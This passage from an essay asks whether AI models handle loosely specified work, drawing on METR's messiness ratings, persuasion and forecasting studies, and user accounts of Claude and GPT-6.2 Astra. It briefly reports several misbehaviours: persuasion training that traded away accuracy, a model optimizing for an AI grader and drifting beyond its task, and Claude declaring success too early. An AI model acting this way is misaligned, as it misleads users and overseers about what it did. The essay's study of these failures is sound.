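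Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail. Even if experts normally accepted 30% of such work, they would reject two cases in a row about half the time. But the contrast between competent engineering and unacceptable research resembles the difference between METR's test results and its reviewers' judgments.

### What makes a task messy?

METR has also tried to measure how loosely tasks are specified. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues rated tasks on 16 features that make real work difficult, and called the total a task's messiness. The features include whether a mistake is irreversible, whether the situation changes while the model is working, and whether the instructions leave out how the result will be scored.

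Longer tasks are harder for models, so METR compared each task's success rate with what its length would predict. The success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point of messiness. If models succeed on 60% of tasks of a certain length with a messiness score of 2, we would expect them to succeed on about 36% of equally long tasks with a score of 5.

Messiness accounted for only about a quarter of the remaining variation. METR's tasks were also fairly tidy, with an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16 and none above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Extending the line that far would predict almost total failure, which is a good reason not to trust the line outside the range METR tested.

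A later METR report, which Cooper and colleagues quote, found that agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts" but were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to check and a model can try many approaches.

### Persuasion and forecasting

Models appear to be good at some work that people can't reduce to rules, such as persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

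Nobody can write down a rule for a persuasive conversation, and a model has to respond to whatever the other person says. Success at persuasion is therefore strong evidence that language models are good at more than mathematics, programming and puzzles.

But only the method is loosely specified. The goal is fixed before the conversation starts, and the researcher can measure success by counting the money donated or by asking people their opinion before and after. A developer could run thousands of conversations at once and reward whatever worked. Donations are a much noisier signal than a proof checker's result, but random noise averages out over many conversations.

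An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), shows that such a measure can leave out accuracy. Training models specifically to persuade raised their persuasiveness by up to 51%, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A charity that asked for "a good conversation with our supporters" would probably want the model to persuade them somewhat without telling them anything untrue.

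Forecasting is similar. A forecaster has to weigh news, history and hunches with no rule for combining them, but events eventually settle who was right. Tournaments commonly use the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability $p$, the score is

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

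In summer 2025 a system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with several hundred entrants. That October the best language model on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test where lower scores are better, scored 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, scored 0.081. The test's makers extrapolated that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Even these year-old results put language models ahead of most people who enter such contests.

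A person still has to turn a vague question like "Will the new rota work?" into one that a forecasting tournament can score, such as "Will fewer than three staff resign by June?", and that person may choose the wrong thing to count. Perfect forecasts of resignations would be useful to the kennel's manager, but she couldn't learn from them whether resignations were the right thing to worry about.

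Persuasion and forecasting are therefore more like image classification than like planning the spring, because people can record the outcome even though nobody can define the skill required. Success at these tasks shows that models do well at work far beyond exact reasoning, but it doesn't show how they cope when the goal itself is unsettled.

### Two accounts from people who use the models

In *Vibe physics*, Matthew Schwartz (2026), a physicist at Harvard, describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in theoretical physics. The work took two weeks instead of the usual year and went through more than 110 drafts. Schwartz had to correct Claude's writing and redirect the model when it reached dead ends.

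Schwartz (2026) writes in *Claude-shaped science* that he later stopped treating Claude as a graduate student and looked for problems that suited it. This led him to build BootLoops, a set of tools for exact calculations. Claude found uses for them in fields such as ecology and population genetics, because similar calculations occur in unrelated sciences.

NDTV Profit reports that the output included 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months, and 30 difficult integrals from particle physics, 15 of which nobody had calculated before. Many of the early results outside physics were correct but uninteresting. An ecologist told Schwartz that one of them would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped turn it into a better model.

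Schwartz says he can judge Claude's claims in physics but tends to just agree with it in other fields. He also says Claude declares success too early and can't be trusted to know what is interesting. His account appeared on Anthropic's website, so its praise of Claude calls for more caution than its complaints. It is one scientist's experience, but it fits TASTE fairly well, because Claude could do the calculation but specialists had to say whether it was worth doing.

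Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews new models, reached a harsher verdict in November on GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it optimizes for what an AI grader would mark highly, which may not match the user's intent, and that it drifts beyond the task it was given.

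Most of the user reactions he collected were negative. Before the release, the media company Every tried the model on its staff's real work and found that the model's writing had got worse and that it stopped too early when building software. Nobody at Every who tried the model switched back to it. Other users were delighted, particularly with its mathematics. One said it had finished a project he had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5.

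These are anecdotes from people who chose to comment and were used to other models' habits. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". If Mowshowitz is right about the cause, GPT-6.2 Astra has the weakness we would expect from the experiments on reward models, but his review can't show how OpenAI trained it.

### Is the gap narrowing?

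To answer this, researchers have to give the same test to successive models. A complaint about one new model isn't enough, because the users and their requests change from one release to the next. The few researchers who have run such tests got different results.

Five successive versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 5, showed no clear improvement on TASTE, scoring 54%, 45%, 49%, 55% and 51%. Between the last two versions, Claude's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 1.5% to 30.2%. TASTE has so few pairs that it could easily miss a gain of 5 points, but it would probably have detected a gain of 25.

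Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, by contrast, have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that scores on the human-rated part will start to approach their ceiling in about a year. The gap between those scores and scores on the exact part should shrink in the meantime, if only because Fable 5 already scores 98% on the exact questions and has almost no room to improve.

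METR's maintainers approved more of the newer models' code than of the older models'. But their approval rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, so the gap between the two measures widened from the mid-2024 models to the late-2025 models. METR is less sure of this trend than of the gap itself. Its earlier study of messiness found that models had improved at similar rates on the tidier and messier halves of its tasks. However, that study ended with the models of early 2025, and even its messier tasks were scored automatically.

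The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports a more optimistic result from inside Anthropic, which compared the next step that Claude proposed in real research sessions with the human researcher's own. Claude's step was judged better in 50% of cases with Opus 4.7 and in 60% with Mythos, a more capable model. Anthropic was measuring its own products, the report is second-hand, and the comparison's value depends on who judged the steps. Choosing the next step in a project already under way is also easier than choosing the project.

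Models have therefore improved at some loosely specified work, but these tests don't show that the gap is narrowing in general. One of TASTE's makers expects companies to vary their training and keep whatever raises scores on tests like TASTE. The same person doubts that the gains would spread far, because models would probably be much stronger already if improving at one hard-to-check task readily made them better at others.
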